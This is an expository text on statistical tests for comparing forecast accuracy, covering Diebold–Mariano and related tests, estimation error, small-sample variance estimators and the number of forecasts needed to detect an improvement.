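*In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) develops a test for this second question that uses all the data. If an extra predictor improves the forecast by exactly as much as estimating its coefficient worsens it, the true coefficient is one standard error from zero, as μ = σ/√m is in the example. The null hypothesis therefore sets the coefficient at that value instead of zero. For one extra predictor, a 10 percent test then requires a t-statistic above about 2.28 in absolute value, where the ordinary test requires 1.645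 (5.217 and 2.706 when squared).

Research on the null of equal accuracy at the true parameters goes back to West's 1996 paper on non-nested models. He showed that the mean score difference remains approximately normal, but that estimation error can change its variance. If the analyst estimates the parameters once, the extra variance is proportional to n/m, where n is the number of forecasts and m is the number of observations used for estimation. According to Clark and McCracken's survey, the correction disappears in two common situations, when there are few forecasts relative to the estimation data, or when the model's parameters minimise the same score that the evaluator uses, such as a least-squares equation judged on squared error. In the second case, a small error in the parameters barely changes the expected score because the score is at its minimum.

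Hansen and Timmermann argue in *Comment*, a 2015 response to Diebold's retrospective article, that the handicap on larger models usefully protects against searching through many models for one that happens to fit. They simulated all 4,845 equations that use four of 20 useless predictors. Out of sample, the best of these equations had about a 5 percent chance of beating the true baseline by a margin that a single such equation reaches 5 percent of the time on the data used to fit it. That protection depends on the ordinary cutoffs, and it weakens once the analyst adds back the penalty for complexity, as the Clark–West test does. The test is therefore easiest to trust when the analyst chose the larger model before looking at the results.

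### Keeping the estimation window fixed

Giacomini and White test the forecasts as estimated. Their theory keeps the length of the estimation window bounded while the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error never disappears. This also deals with nesting, because a model with noisy estimates keeps producing forecasts that differ from the baseline's, which keeps the long-run variance above zero. The unadjusted statistic is then approximately normal in a long record. In their survey, Clark and McCracken call the result "extremely powerful" but note that it excludes an expanding window, which uses all past data at each date. With such a window, the estimates would approach the true parameters, and the null hypothesis would change as the sample grew.

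Giacomini and White allowed two kinds of bounded window, a rolling window that drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives and a fixed window used to estimate the parameters once. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gave a counterexample for the fixed window in which the statistic grows without limit although the null hypothesis is true. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, works through the algebra for a no-change forecast and an estimated average, as in the price example.

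Let a be the error in the single estimate of the trend, and let ε be the month's shock. The score difference is

d = μ² − a² + 2ε(μ + a).

The shocks average out over a long record, but the estimation error a is the same every month, so the mean difference settles at μ² − a². Averaged over all possible estimates, this is zero, because a² has an expected value of σ²/m = μ². For any one estimate, it is almost never zero. With normal shocks, the model beats the baseline for 68 percent of estimates and loses for the rest. In either case, enough forecasts guarantee a rejection. The differences have a stable mean and variance, which Diebold had considered sufficient for a normal limit, but they all share the same a, so even differences far apart in time are correlated.

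The objection rules out using the test to judge the method. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether this particular equation, with its existing coefficients, beats a no-change forecast. For that question, *a* is a fixed number and the remaining variation comes from independent shocks, so the ordinary test is valid in the price example.

With a rolling window, the normal limit holds, but successive estimates share most of their data. McCracken shows that even one-step score differences can therefore be correlated across the whole length of the window, which makes their long-run variance hard to estimate. In his simulations, the test rejected a true null hypothesis between 3 and 9 percent of the time for one-step forecasts and up to 20 percent at longer horizons. Shin and Schor repeated the simulations with variance estimators that include longer lags and cutoffs that allow for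 noise in those estimators, which largely solved the variance problem. For 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, the original test rejected 16 percent of the time, while two of the newer tests rejected 5.2 and 4.5 percent of the time.

Another approach, from Zhu and Timmermann, avoids estimating the covariances by dividing the record into blocks and applying a t-test to the block means. They studied the same two forecasts, no change and a rolling average, with strongly skewed shocks. With 100 forecasts and a window of three observations, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true null hypothesis 20 percent of the time, while a t-test on two block means did so 6 percent of the time. Two blocks leave only one degree of freedom, so the test loses power. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts and all tests set to the same true size, the two-block test detected a real difference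 19 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the original test.

McCracken goes further in objecting to the conditional null, which requires equal expected scores on every occasion. His *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020) shows that this null can hold by constructing a series for which a no-change forecast and a rolling average satisfy it. But, like Zhu and Timmermann, he considers such cases very unlikely. He illustrates the problem with inflation forecasts from three banks. Under squared error, if one bank's forecasts satisfy the conditional null with each of the other two, those two must always issue identical forecasts.

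### A test for forecasts of unknown origin

West's correction requires knowing the model, the estimation method and the amount of data behind each forecast, which outsiders rarely know for survey participants or commercial forecasters. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) propose a test that doesn't require this information in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*.

The test takes the mean score difference over every run of w consecutive occasions, divides each mean by its standard error, and keeps the largest in absolute value. The analyst rescales this maximum and compares it with a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent draws. In the theory, w grows with the record but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it. Estimation error affects the ordinary test when the evaluation sample is large relative to the estimation data. Each run is small relative to that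 data, so the effect disappears from every run and, as the paper proves, from the maximum too.

How much the new test helps depends on how the forecasters estimated their models. The simulations compare pairs of models that are equally accurate under squared error. With least-squares estimates, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected between 4 and 7 percent of the time in the settings reported, so the new test was not needed, as West's theory predicts. With instrumental variables, an estimation method that does not minimise squared error, the Diebold–Mariano test's rejection rate reached 45 percent for 300 forecasts and 50 initial observations. The new test rejected 19 percent of the time in the same setting, which is much lower but still well above 5 percent. For 50 forecasts and 500 initial observations, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected 15 percent of the time and the new test 4 percent.

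A second version divides each run by a local estimate of the variance, which protects the test when volatility changes over time. After a late rise in the variance, this version rejected between 4 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 75 percent for an older moving-window test without this protection.

The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at their true parameters on every occasion, so a rejection may reflect one short episode rather than an overall advantage. The test showed that the Survey of Professional Forecasters outperformed no-change and autoregressive forecasts mainly in recessions and was comparable to them in calmer times. The test can miss real differences in short records. In some simulations where one forecast was better for only part of a 50-occasion record, it rejected about 2 or 3 percent of the time. Its theory also doesn't cover a nested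 baseline that is true, because the score differences at the true parameters are then all zero and have no variance to divide by.

### Matching the test to the baseline

A fixed rule such as no change or last season's value has no estimated parameters. If the competing forecasts come from a survey, a committee or a commercial supplier, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test can be used to judge which set of forecasts was better. But if they come from a model that reduces to the rule when some parameters are zero, the comparison is nested, even though the baseline was not estimated. For one-step forecasts from a rolling window, this is the case in which the Clark–West statistic has an exact normal limit.

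A baseline that is an estimated average needs more care. If the average uses all past data and the score is squared error, its estimation error hardly matters in a long comparison with an outside forecast, because the average is the least-squares estimate. If it comes from a rolling window, the result applies to that window length, and the standard error must allow for the overlap between successive averages. If it is computed once and kept for the whole record, the result applies only to that number.

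For a nested model, the choice of test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The Clark–West test is suitable for checking whether an extra predictor contains any information, provided that the score is squared error. To decide whether to use the larger model next month, the evaluator needs to compare the forecasts as estimated, either by testing the unadjusted difference with a rolling window that is short relative to the record or by using a later test by Clark and McCracken that also allows an expanding window. The evaluator should report the unadjusted mean difference in either case. In the output-growth example, someone who saw only the Clark–West statistic would have recommended the forecast with the larger error.

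## How often does the test reject wrongly in a short sample?

In short samples, a 5 percent Diebold–Mariano test often rejects a true null hypothesis more than 5 percent of the time. In simulations by Shin and Schor with 25 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, the original version of the test rejected a true null about 35 percent of the time.

The test's weak point is the long-run variance, which the analyst has to estimate from the same few observations as the mean. If the estimate is too small, the standard error is also too small and the statistic is too large.

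### Why the variance estimate is usually too small

The sample autocovariances measure deviations from the observed mean d̄, and these deviations always sum to zero. This has an awkward consequence. Adding up the sample autocovariances at every possible lag gives

γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₙ₋₁) = (1/n) × (sum of the deviations)² = 0,

whatever the data. The analyst therefore cannot simply include all the lags. Stopping earlier avoids an estimate of exactly zero, but subtracting the mean still tends to pull the estimate down.

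Stopping too early leaves out real dependence. If the correlation between score differences j occasions apart is ρʲ, the long-run variance is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the ordinary variance, which is 3 times at ρ = 0.5 and 19 times at ρ = 0.9. For one-step forecasts, the 1995 rule uses only the ordinary variance. At ρ = 0.5, its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 1.73, and a 5 percent test rejects a true null hypothesis about 26 percent of the time, even in a very long record.

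Including more lags reduces this error but makes the estimate noisier, since each extra autocovariance adds its own estimation error. This noise alone causes false rejections, because the statistic is very large whenever the denominator happens to be very small. The usual cutoff of 1.96 does not account for this noise.

### Negative estimates

The 1995 estimator can be negative, as it was for the invented year with forecasts made two months ahead. Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare. In a 2017 paper, Harvey and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for each combination of sample size and horizon, with two equally accurate forecasts judged on squared error. The table gives the percentage of records with a negative estimate when the forecast errors were independent.

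| Evaluation sample | 2 steps ahead | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 42.2 |
| n = 16 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 21.7 |
| n = 32 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| n = 64 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Correlated errors made negative estimates somewhat less common. But about a third of the estimates were negative in a simulation modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 quarterly forecasts made three years ahead.

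Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects. With 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, a 10 percent test using this rule rejected a true null hypothesis 34 percent of the time. The rejection rate was 14.5 percent when the ordinary variance replaced the negative estimate, and 12.3 percent when a negative estimate counted as a failure to reject. When the errors were strongly correlated, the last two rates rose to 20.8 and 15.6 percent.

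The best remedy was to switch to the weighted periodogram, an estimator that cannot be negative, and use a cutoff that allows for its noise. The test then rejected 9.2 and 11.8 percent of the time in the same two settings. It had trouble only in samples of eight forecasts, where Harvey and colleagues had to make the estimate even noisier to keep the rejection rate near 10 percent.

### Averaging over more lags and widening the cutoff

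The periodogram test is an example of fixed-smoothing inference. The usual theory poorly describes a record with 40 observations and nine lags, because it assumes that the number of lags becomes a negligible fraction of the record as the record grows. Under that assumption, the variance estimate converges to the true value and the statistic's distribution becomes normal.

Under fixed-smoothing theory, the bandwidth stays a constant fraction of the sample size, so the variance estimate remains random however large the sample is. The distribution of the test statistic therefore accounts for the noise in its denominator. The analyst uses a variance estimate that is noisier but less biased, and compares the statistic with a wider cutoff. Coroneo and Iacone (2020) studied this approach for the Diebold–Mariano test in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*.

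**Bartlett weights.** The estimate is

γ̂₀ + 2 × [(1 − 1/M)γ̂₁ + (1 − 2/M)γ̂₂ + … + (1/M)γ̂ₘ₋₁], with m = M,

so the weights fall in a straight line and reach zero at lag M. These weights guarantee that the estimate is never negative. With b = M/n, the cutoff for a two-sided 5 percent test is approximately

1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³,

a formula that the economists Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang published in 2005. It gives the familiar 1.96 when b is close to 0 and 4.81 when M equals the whole record. A common rule sets M to 1.3√n, rounded up. For n = 40, M is 9, b is 0.225 and the cutoff is 2.64.

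**Cosine waves.** The mean is uncertain mainly because the score differences may drift slowly up and down, and this estimator measures the slow movements directly. For each j from 1 to B, the analyst computes

cⱼ = √(2/n) × the sum over t of dₜ cos[πj(t − ½)/n].

The first wave falls once over the whole record, the second falls and rises again, and so on. If the waves are slow enough, each cⱼ² has an expected value close to the long-run variance, so the average of the cⱼ² estimates that variance. The cⱼ also behave approximately like B independent normal draws, so the statistic follows Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. The usual rule sets B to 0.4n^(2/3), rounded down. For n = 40, B is 4 and the cutoff is 2.78. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* uses this version with 4 degrees of freedom for samples of 36 to 42 forecasts.

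The weighted periodogram estimator uses waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the record. Each wave enters as both a sine and a cosine, so m waves give 2m coefficients, and the test uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. A common choice for m is the cube root of n, rounded down. For n = 40, that gives three waves, six degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.45.

With 40 observations, the ordinary t-test has 39 degrees of freedom because it assumes that fast and slow movements are equally strong, so month-to-month changes also show how much the mean can drift. If that assumption is wrong, only the slow movements are informative. A short record contains few of them, which is why a test that doesn't rely on the assumption has only four or six degrees of freedom.

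### Forty quarters of output growth

Shin and Schor apply all these versions of the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters' current-quarter forecasts of US output growth from 2007 to 2016, comparing their squared errors with those of a no-change forecast.

| Variance estimate | Reference distribution | Statistic | Two-sided 5% cutoff | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variance (1995 test) | normal | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
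| Ordinary variance, small-sample correction | t, 39 degrees of freedom | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Bartlett, M = 4 | normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Bartlett, M = 9 | fixed-smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Cosine, 4 waves | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Periodogram, 3 waves | t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |

The mean score difference is the same in every row. The cosine estimate gives a standard error about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary one, and this lowers the statistic from 2.79 to 1.83. The p-value rises from 0.5 percent to 14 percent.

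The two Bartlett rows have almost the same statistic but different cutoffs. With M = 4, the fixed-smoothing cutoff is 2.26, so even the statistic of 2.24 would just miss it. When Shin and Schor ran the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test for a range of M, it rejected only at M = 1, 2 and 3, the values that allow for the least dependence. Their software plots the results across this range, along with the simulated false rejections and loss of power at each M. They advise preferring the fixed-smoothing result when the two kinds of test disagree.

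The tests often disagree in records of this length. Shin and Schor also replicate the tables of Coroneo and Iacone, who compared the survey's forecasts with a no-change forecast for four US series (output growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate) at five horizons in three separate decades. Of these 60 comparisons, each covering 40 quarters, the 1995 test rejected at the 5 percent level in 27, the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test in 13 and the periodogram test in 10.

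In the abstract of an early version of *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, Coroneo and Iacone called the survey's predictive ability "partially spurious, especially in the last decade". That may be too harsh, since a failure to reject with 40 quarters could mean either that the survey had lost its advantage or that the record was too short to detect it. Over all 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the two fixed-smoothing statistics for current-quarter growth were 4.47 and 5.21, far above their cutoffs.

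### Rejection rates in simulations

Shin and Schor adapted McCracken's simulations to measure how often each version of the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, since nobody knows whether the null is true in real data. In these simulations, a forecast of zero and a rolling average are equally accurate by construction, but their score differences are correlated. The table gives the percentage of false rejections for 5 percent tests with 25 forecasts, averaged over windows of 25 to 175 observations.

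| Version | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 test | 6.5 | 12.0 | 34.8 |
| With small-sample correction | 4.8 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| Bartlett, few lags, normal cutoff | 8.8 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Bartlett, many lags, normal cutoff | 13.9 | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| Bartlett, many lags, fixed-smoothing cutoff | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Cosine, t cutoff | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same statistic. Adding lags without widening the cutoff made the test reject wrongly more often than using few lags did. An analyst would run into this problem by taking a longer M from one source and the 1.96 cutoff from another. The small-sample correction was enough for one-step forecasts but not for 12-step forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, most versions rejected between 2 and 6 percent of the time.

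Fixed smoothing does not necessarily reduce power. With 75 one-step forecasts and cutoffs adjusted so that every test had a true size of 5 percent, the Bartlett test detected a real difference 12.7 percent of the time, the cosine test 12.1 percent and the 1995 test 8.6 percent, all of which are low.

However, Harvey and colleagues found that the periodogram test was clearly less likely to detect a real difference between one-step forecasts when the score differences were uncorrelated. With 16 forecasts and one method's error variance seven times the other's, a 10 percent test with the small-sample correction detected the difference 82 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the periodogram test. When the differences are uncorrelated, the ordinary variance is correct, and using only the slow movements discards information. They recommend the corrected test for one-step forecasts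 and the periodogram test for longer horizons.

The invented year from the earlier sections is a more extreme example. For its twelve one-month-ahead forecasts, the corrected statistic was 1.72, below the two-sided cutoff of 2.20. The Bartlett statistic with M = 5 is 5.2, against a cutoff of 3.23, and the cosine statistic, which uses only two waves, is 13.2 against 4.30, so both reject easily. Good and bad months happened to alternate, so there was almost no slow movement and the estimated long-run variance is close to zero. The mean is much more precise than the t-test assumes if the alternation is a real feature of the forecasts, but not if it is a coincidence. With one-month forecasts and no known reason for alternation, the t-test is the more sensible choice, but the analyst should make that choice before seeing the results.

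Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing tests also had the correct size in small samples of density forecasts, which give a whole probability distribution. *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (2026) proposes tests that require no choice of M or number of waves. In its simulations, the conventional tests rejected too often as the horizon and the persistence of the data increased, while one of the new tests stayed close to its nominal size throughout.

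These results assume a stable process. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) simulates Diebold–Mariano tests on data that change over time or contain outliers. Most variance estimators led to too many false rejections. One fixed-smoothing method never rejected a true null hypothesis, but it may also miss real differences. Only estimators designed for changing data gave tests that rejected a true null hypothesis at close to the intended rate.

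### When the baseline makes score differences persistent

The wider cutoffs work if the dependence dies out quickly relative to the length of the record. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* shows that this condition can fail in a comparison with a naive baseline, even if the forecast's own errors are nearly independent.

Suppose the outcome is

yₜ = α + xₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where x is a slow-moving predictor with mean zero and u is an unpredictable shock. The predictor's correlation from one period to the next is φ. The baseline always forecasts the average, α, and its error is xₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The competing forecast uses the predictor but wrongly leaves out the constant, so its error is α + uₜ. The score difference is

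dₜ = (xₜ₋₁ + uₜ)² − (α + uₜ)²  
= xₜ₋₁² − α² + 2uₜ(xₜ₋₁ − α).

The forecast's errors are independent over time, but the score difference contains xₜ₋₁², which has a correlation of φ² from one period to the next. When x is far from zero, the constant baseline forecasts badly for many periods in a row.

The paper's real-data example compares an autoregression with several baselines, including the average of the previous ten years, in forecasting euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020 (44 quarterly outcomes). One quarter ahead, the autoregression's mean squared error was 0.135 and the ten-year average's was 0.970, a skill score of 0.86. The autoregression's squared errors were almost uncorrelated from one quarter to the next (−0.09), but the score differences had a correlation of 0.85. The periodogram statistic with three waves was 2.09, below the cutoff of 2.45, so the test did not reject equal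 accuracy even though the baseline's mean squared error was about seven times as large.

With 12 waves, the statistic was 3.67, far above its cutoff of 2.06. The paper discards that result because a test using many waves rejects too easily when the differences are this persistent. It attributes the non-rejections to low power. But then the main evidence against equal accuracy is the size of the gap, not any of the tests.

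In simulations with the equation above, the test loses its power and makes false rejections instead. The table gives the percentage of rejections for a 5 percent periodogram test with 50 forecasts and three waves. In the last column, the forecast's expected squared error is 1 lower than the baseline's.

| Persistence of the predictor (φ) | Forecasts equally accurate | Forecast better than baseline |
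|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 72.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 40.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 19.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.95 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.99 | 66.9 | 66.6 |

The test's power falls from 73 percent to about 6 percent as φ rises to 0.8, where the test rejects more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when one is better. Above 0.8, the test rejects often again, but it does so almost as often, or more often, when the forecasts are equally accurate. Doubling the sample to 100 forecasts raises the power at φ = 0.75 only from 8.5 to 18.1 percent.

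The decline occurs partly because persistence makes the forecast's true advantage harder to measure, and partly because that advantage shrinks relative to the noise. The gap stays at 1 while the baseline's errors grow with φ, so the forecast's skill falls from 0.50 at φ = 0 to 0.16 at φ = 0.9.

The test rejects wrongly because highly persistent score differences behave almost like a random walk over a short record. Their mean depends on where the series happened to wander, and the record covers too little of the slow movement to show how uncertain that mean is. The paper proves that if the analyst averages over a small fraction of the possible lags, the statistic grows without limit as the record lengthens, even though the null hypothesis is true. If the fraction is fixed, the statistic stays finite, but its distribution has thicker tails than the cutoffs allow for. That distribution is also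 the same whether or not the expected difference is zero, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

The amount of persistence the test can tolerate depends on the number of observations. A correlation of 0.8 may be harmless with several thousand forecasts but make the test unreliable with 50. As a warning check, the paper recommends a unit root test, which checks whether a series behaves like a random walk. In the inflation example, that test could not rule out a random walk in the score differences one quarter ahead against either baseline. But unit root tests have little power in short records, so the result is a reason for caution and doesn't establish that the differences follow a random walk. The paper also warns that automatic rules for choosing M or the number of waves would avoid the worst choices but would not solve the problem.

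Changing the baseline may help more than changing the variance estimator. A constant forecasts a slow-moving series such as inflation poorly, and its errors persist as long as the series stays away from the constant. A no-change forecast or a simple autoregression follows the series, so its errors are usually less persistent. These baselines are harder to beat, but a real advantage over them may be easier to detect.

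## How many forecasts are needed to detect a real improvement?

A forecast can be better than its baseline and still fail the test for years, because the score differences usually vary by much more than the average gain. The time needed depends on the effect size, which is the expected score difference divided by the standard deviation of the score differences. The effect size has no units, so the same formula works for Brier scores, squared errors and quantile scores.

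### The sample-size formula

Suppose the n score differences are independent, with effect size δ and standard deviation σ. Their expected value is then δσ and the standard error of their mean is σ/√n, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is centred on

δσ / (σ/√n) = δ√n.

In a reasonably long record, the statistic varies around this centre like a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. A two-sided 5 percent test rejects in the forecast's favour if the statistic exceeds 1.960. A normal variable exceeds a value 0.842 below its centre 80 percent of the time. For 80 percent power, the centre must therefore be at 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802, which gives

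n = 2.802² / δ² = 7.85 / δ².

*Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, gives the same relation for a fixed amount of data, where the smallest detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors. For 40 quarterly forecasts, that is an effect size of 2.80/√40 = 0.44.

The 80 percent target is a convention that *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, 2017) traces to medical research. The table shows the number of forecasts needed for three levels of power.

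| Effect size | 50% power | 80% power | 90% power | Years of monthly forecasts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 42 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 87 | 117 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 196 | 263 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 384 | 785 | 1,051 | 65 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of forecasts needed. A one-sided test reduces the constant from 7.85 to 6.18, so it needs about a fifth fewer forecasts.

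The formula treats the standard deviation as known. An analyst who estimates it and uses Student's t distribution needs two or three more observations, for example 34 instead of 31 at an effect size of 0.5. Coelho (2026) shows in *Comparing tail forecasts* that, for forecasts of extreme outcomes, the amount of evidence depends on how many outcomes fall beyond a forecast rather than on the length of the record.

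### How large are effect sizes in practice?

Small effect sizes are common even when one forecaster is clearly worse. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events with a true probability of 50 percent. One forecaster states 50 percent and the other is always ten percentage points off. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.01 on average, while the standard deviation of the score difference is 0.1. This gives an effect size of 0.1, so a test needs 785 questions for 80 percent power. The worse forecaster has a 16 percent chance of getting the better average score over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400.

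MacKay also derives a bound that can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. If two forecasters' probabilities on n questions typically differ by g (the root mean square of the gaps), the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most g/√n. With g = 0.1 and 100 questions, the averages should differ by more than 0.02, twice the bound, before anyone concludes that one forecaster is better. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

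Effect sizes can also vary widely within a single study. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) simulated financial returns with frequent extreme values and fitted the same oversimplified model to them in several ways. They calculated that a test would need only about 20 forecasts to show that a version fitted to predict one tail of the distribution predicted that tail better than a version fitted to the opposite tail. The test would need more than 1,500 to show that the same version predicted the tail better than one fitted to the ordinary log score. The two results correspond to effect sizes of about 0.44 and 0.05.

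These counts use the formula 3.84/δ², which sets the average value of the test statistic equal to the 5 percent cutoff. The test would therefore fail to reject in about half of all records of that length, and 80 percent power takes twice as many forecasts.

The effect size also depends on the score. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) calculated the power of five common scores to detect 19 kinds of error in forecasts of several variables at once. Some basic errors were hard to detect with any of them. Even with a proper score, the gap in expected score between the true distribution and a bad forecast may be small compared with the noise.

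### The twelve monthly differences

The invented year of score differences has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.201 (dividing by n − 1), so the estimated effect size is 0.50. For that effect size, the formula gives a required sample of 32 months. If the true effect size is 0.5, a t-test on 12 months has only about 35 percent power, so it will usually fail to reject, as it did here, even though the forecast is better.

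The estimated effect size of 0.50 is very uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.1. The required record is under a year at an effect size of 1.1, but 126 months, or ten and a half years, at 0.25. At zero or below, no record is long enough to show that the forecast is better. Twelve months are therefore too few to complete the evaluation or even to plan its length.

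It is better to start from the smallest improvement that would justify using the forecast. If a gain of 0.05 per month would pay for the forecaster's time and the standard deviation is about 0.2, the effect size is 0.25. An evaluator who cannot wait ten years knows in advance that the test will probably miss an improvement of that size.

### Score differences that are correlated over time

The formula assumes independent differences. As in the previous section, correlations of ρʲ between differences j occasions apart multiply the long-run variance by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and the required number of forecasts grows by the same factor:

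n = (7.85 / δ²) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 31 forecasts needed at an effect size of 0.5 become 94, and the 87 needed at 0.3 become 262. With ρ = 0.8, the factor is 9.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the n correlated ones. In a long record it is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so ten years of monthly forecasts with ρ = 0.5 carry as much information as 40 independent months. Switching from monthly to weekly forecasts adds less information than it seems to, because differences a week apart are usually more strongly correlated than differences a month apart.

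Negative correlation between successive differences raises the effective sample size. In the invented year, good and bad months alternate, and the correlation is −0.63. If the alternation were not a coincidence, the 12 months would give as much information as 53 independent months.

The analyst also has to estimate the long-run variance, which reduces power somewhat. A fixed-smoothing test with six degrees of freedom has a noisier denominator, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.45 and the constant from 7.85 to about 11. With four degrees of freedom, the constant is about 14.

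### How long a record does a 20 percent improvement need?

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, worked out how large an improvement in squared error must be to reach significance. He simulated pairs of error series with equal true variances, so that neither forecast was better. He varied each series' correlation with its own previous value and the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. For each setting he generated up to a million pairs, divided one series' sample variance by the other's, and recorded the ratio that only 5 percent of pairs exceeded. An observed ratio must be above this cutoff to be significant in a one-sided 5 percent test.

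| Correlation of each series with its previous value | Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 80 | n = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
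| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

With ten forecasts and unrelated errors, the baseline's mean squared error must be more than three times the forecast's for the difference to be significant. Ashley concludes that a 20 percent cut in mean squared error typically needs over 100 observations to be significant, and that fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate for comparing models. He treats a 20 percent cut as a ratio of 1.20, but the exact ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so his table implies slightly smaller samples than his summary does. Even at 1.25, 160 forecasts are not enough if the errors are unrelated, and only just enough if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.9 and the errors have little dependence over time, between 40 and 80 are enough.

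The cutoffs are too low to use for planning, because if a forecast's true advantage is exactly at the cutoff, about half of all records will show a smaller advantage and miss significance.

### Why it helps if both forecasts make the same mistakes

The errors of the two forecasts are usually correlated, which makes the score differences vary less and the effect size larger. For normally distributed errors with mean zero, variances B for the baseline and F for the forecast, and correlation r, the variance of the difference in squared errors is

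2B² + 2F² − 4r²BF.

Suppose the forecast cuts the mean squared error by 20 percent, from B = 1 to F = 0.8. The expected score difference is 0.2 whatever the correlation r, but the variance of the difference is 3.28 − 3.2r². The table uses the 7.85 formula and assumes that errors are independent over time.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the differences | Effect size | Forecasts for 80% power |
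|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 0.11 | 644 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 487 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 135 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 77 |

A correlation near 0.9 between the forecast's errors and the baseline's is realistic. If the baseline's error equals the forecast's error plus an unrelated extra error, a 20 percent cut in mean squared error implies a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

In an example from Ashley, an equation for the quarterly growth of US share prices had a 16 percent lower mean squared error than a no-change forecast over 96 quarters, and 8 percent lower than a constant-growth forecast. The equation's errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of each baseline. The Diebold–Mariano p-values were 6 and 22 percent, so even the 16 percent improvement was not significant at the 5 percent level after 24 years of forecasts.

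The other example compares two models of US wheat consumption over only 16 quarters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.99. One model's mean squared error was 19 percent lower, and the difference was significant at 5 percent. But both models made one very large error in the same quarter. Without that quarter, the improvement fell to 15 percent and the p-value rose to about 8 percent.

An analyst who ignores the correlation between the forecasts gives up this advantage. Siegert and colleagues compared two versions of a seasonal temperature forecast over the 17 summers from 1993 to 2009, judging each by its correlation with the observed temperatures. In western Africa, these correlations were 0.75 and 0.69, and the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. In 100,000 simulated records with these values, a commonly used test that treats the forecasts as unrelated never detected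 the improvement, while a test that accounts for their correlation detected it 54 percent of the time. They caution that two forecasts this similar may not differ enough to matter in practice.

The number of forecasts needed varied widely across the other regions. In northeastern Brazil, where the correlation with the observations rose from 0.41 to 0.83, ten summers gave 80 percent power. Central Europe, eastern Asia and western Africa each needed more than 40 summers. At one forecast a year, collecting that many takes decades, although forecasters can shorten the wait by running a new model on past years.

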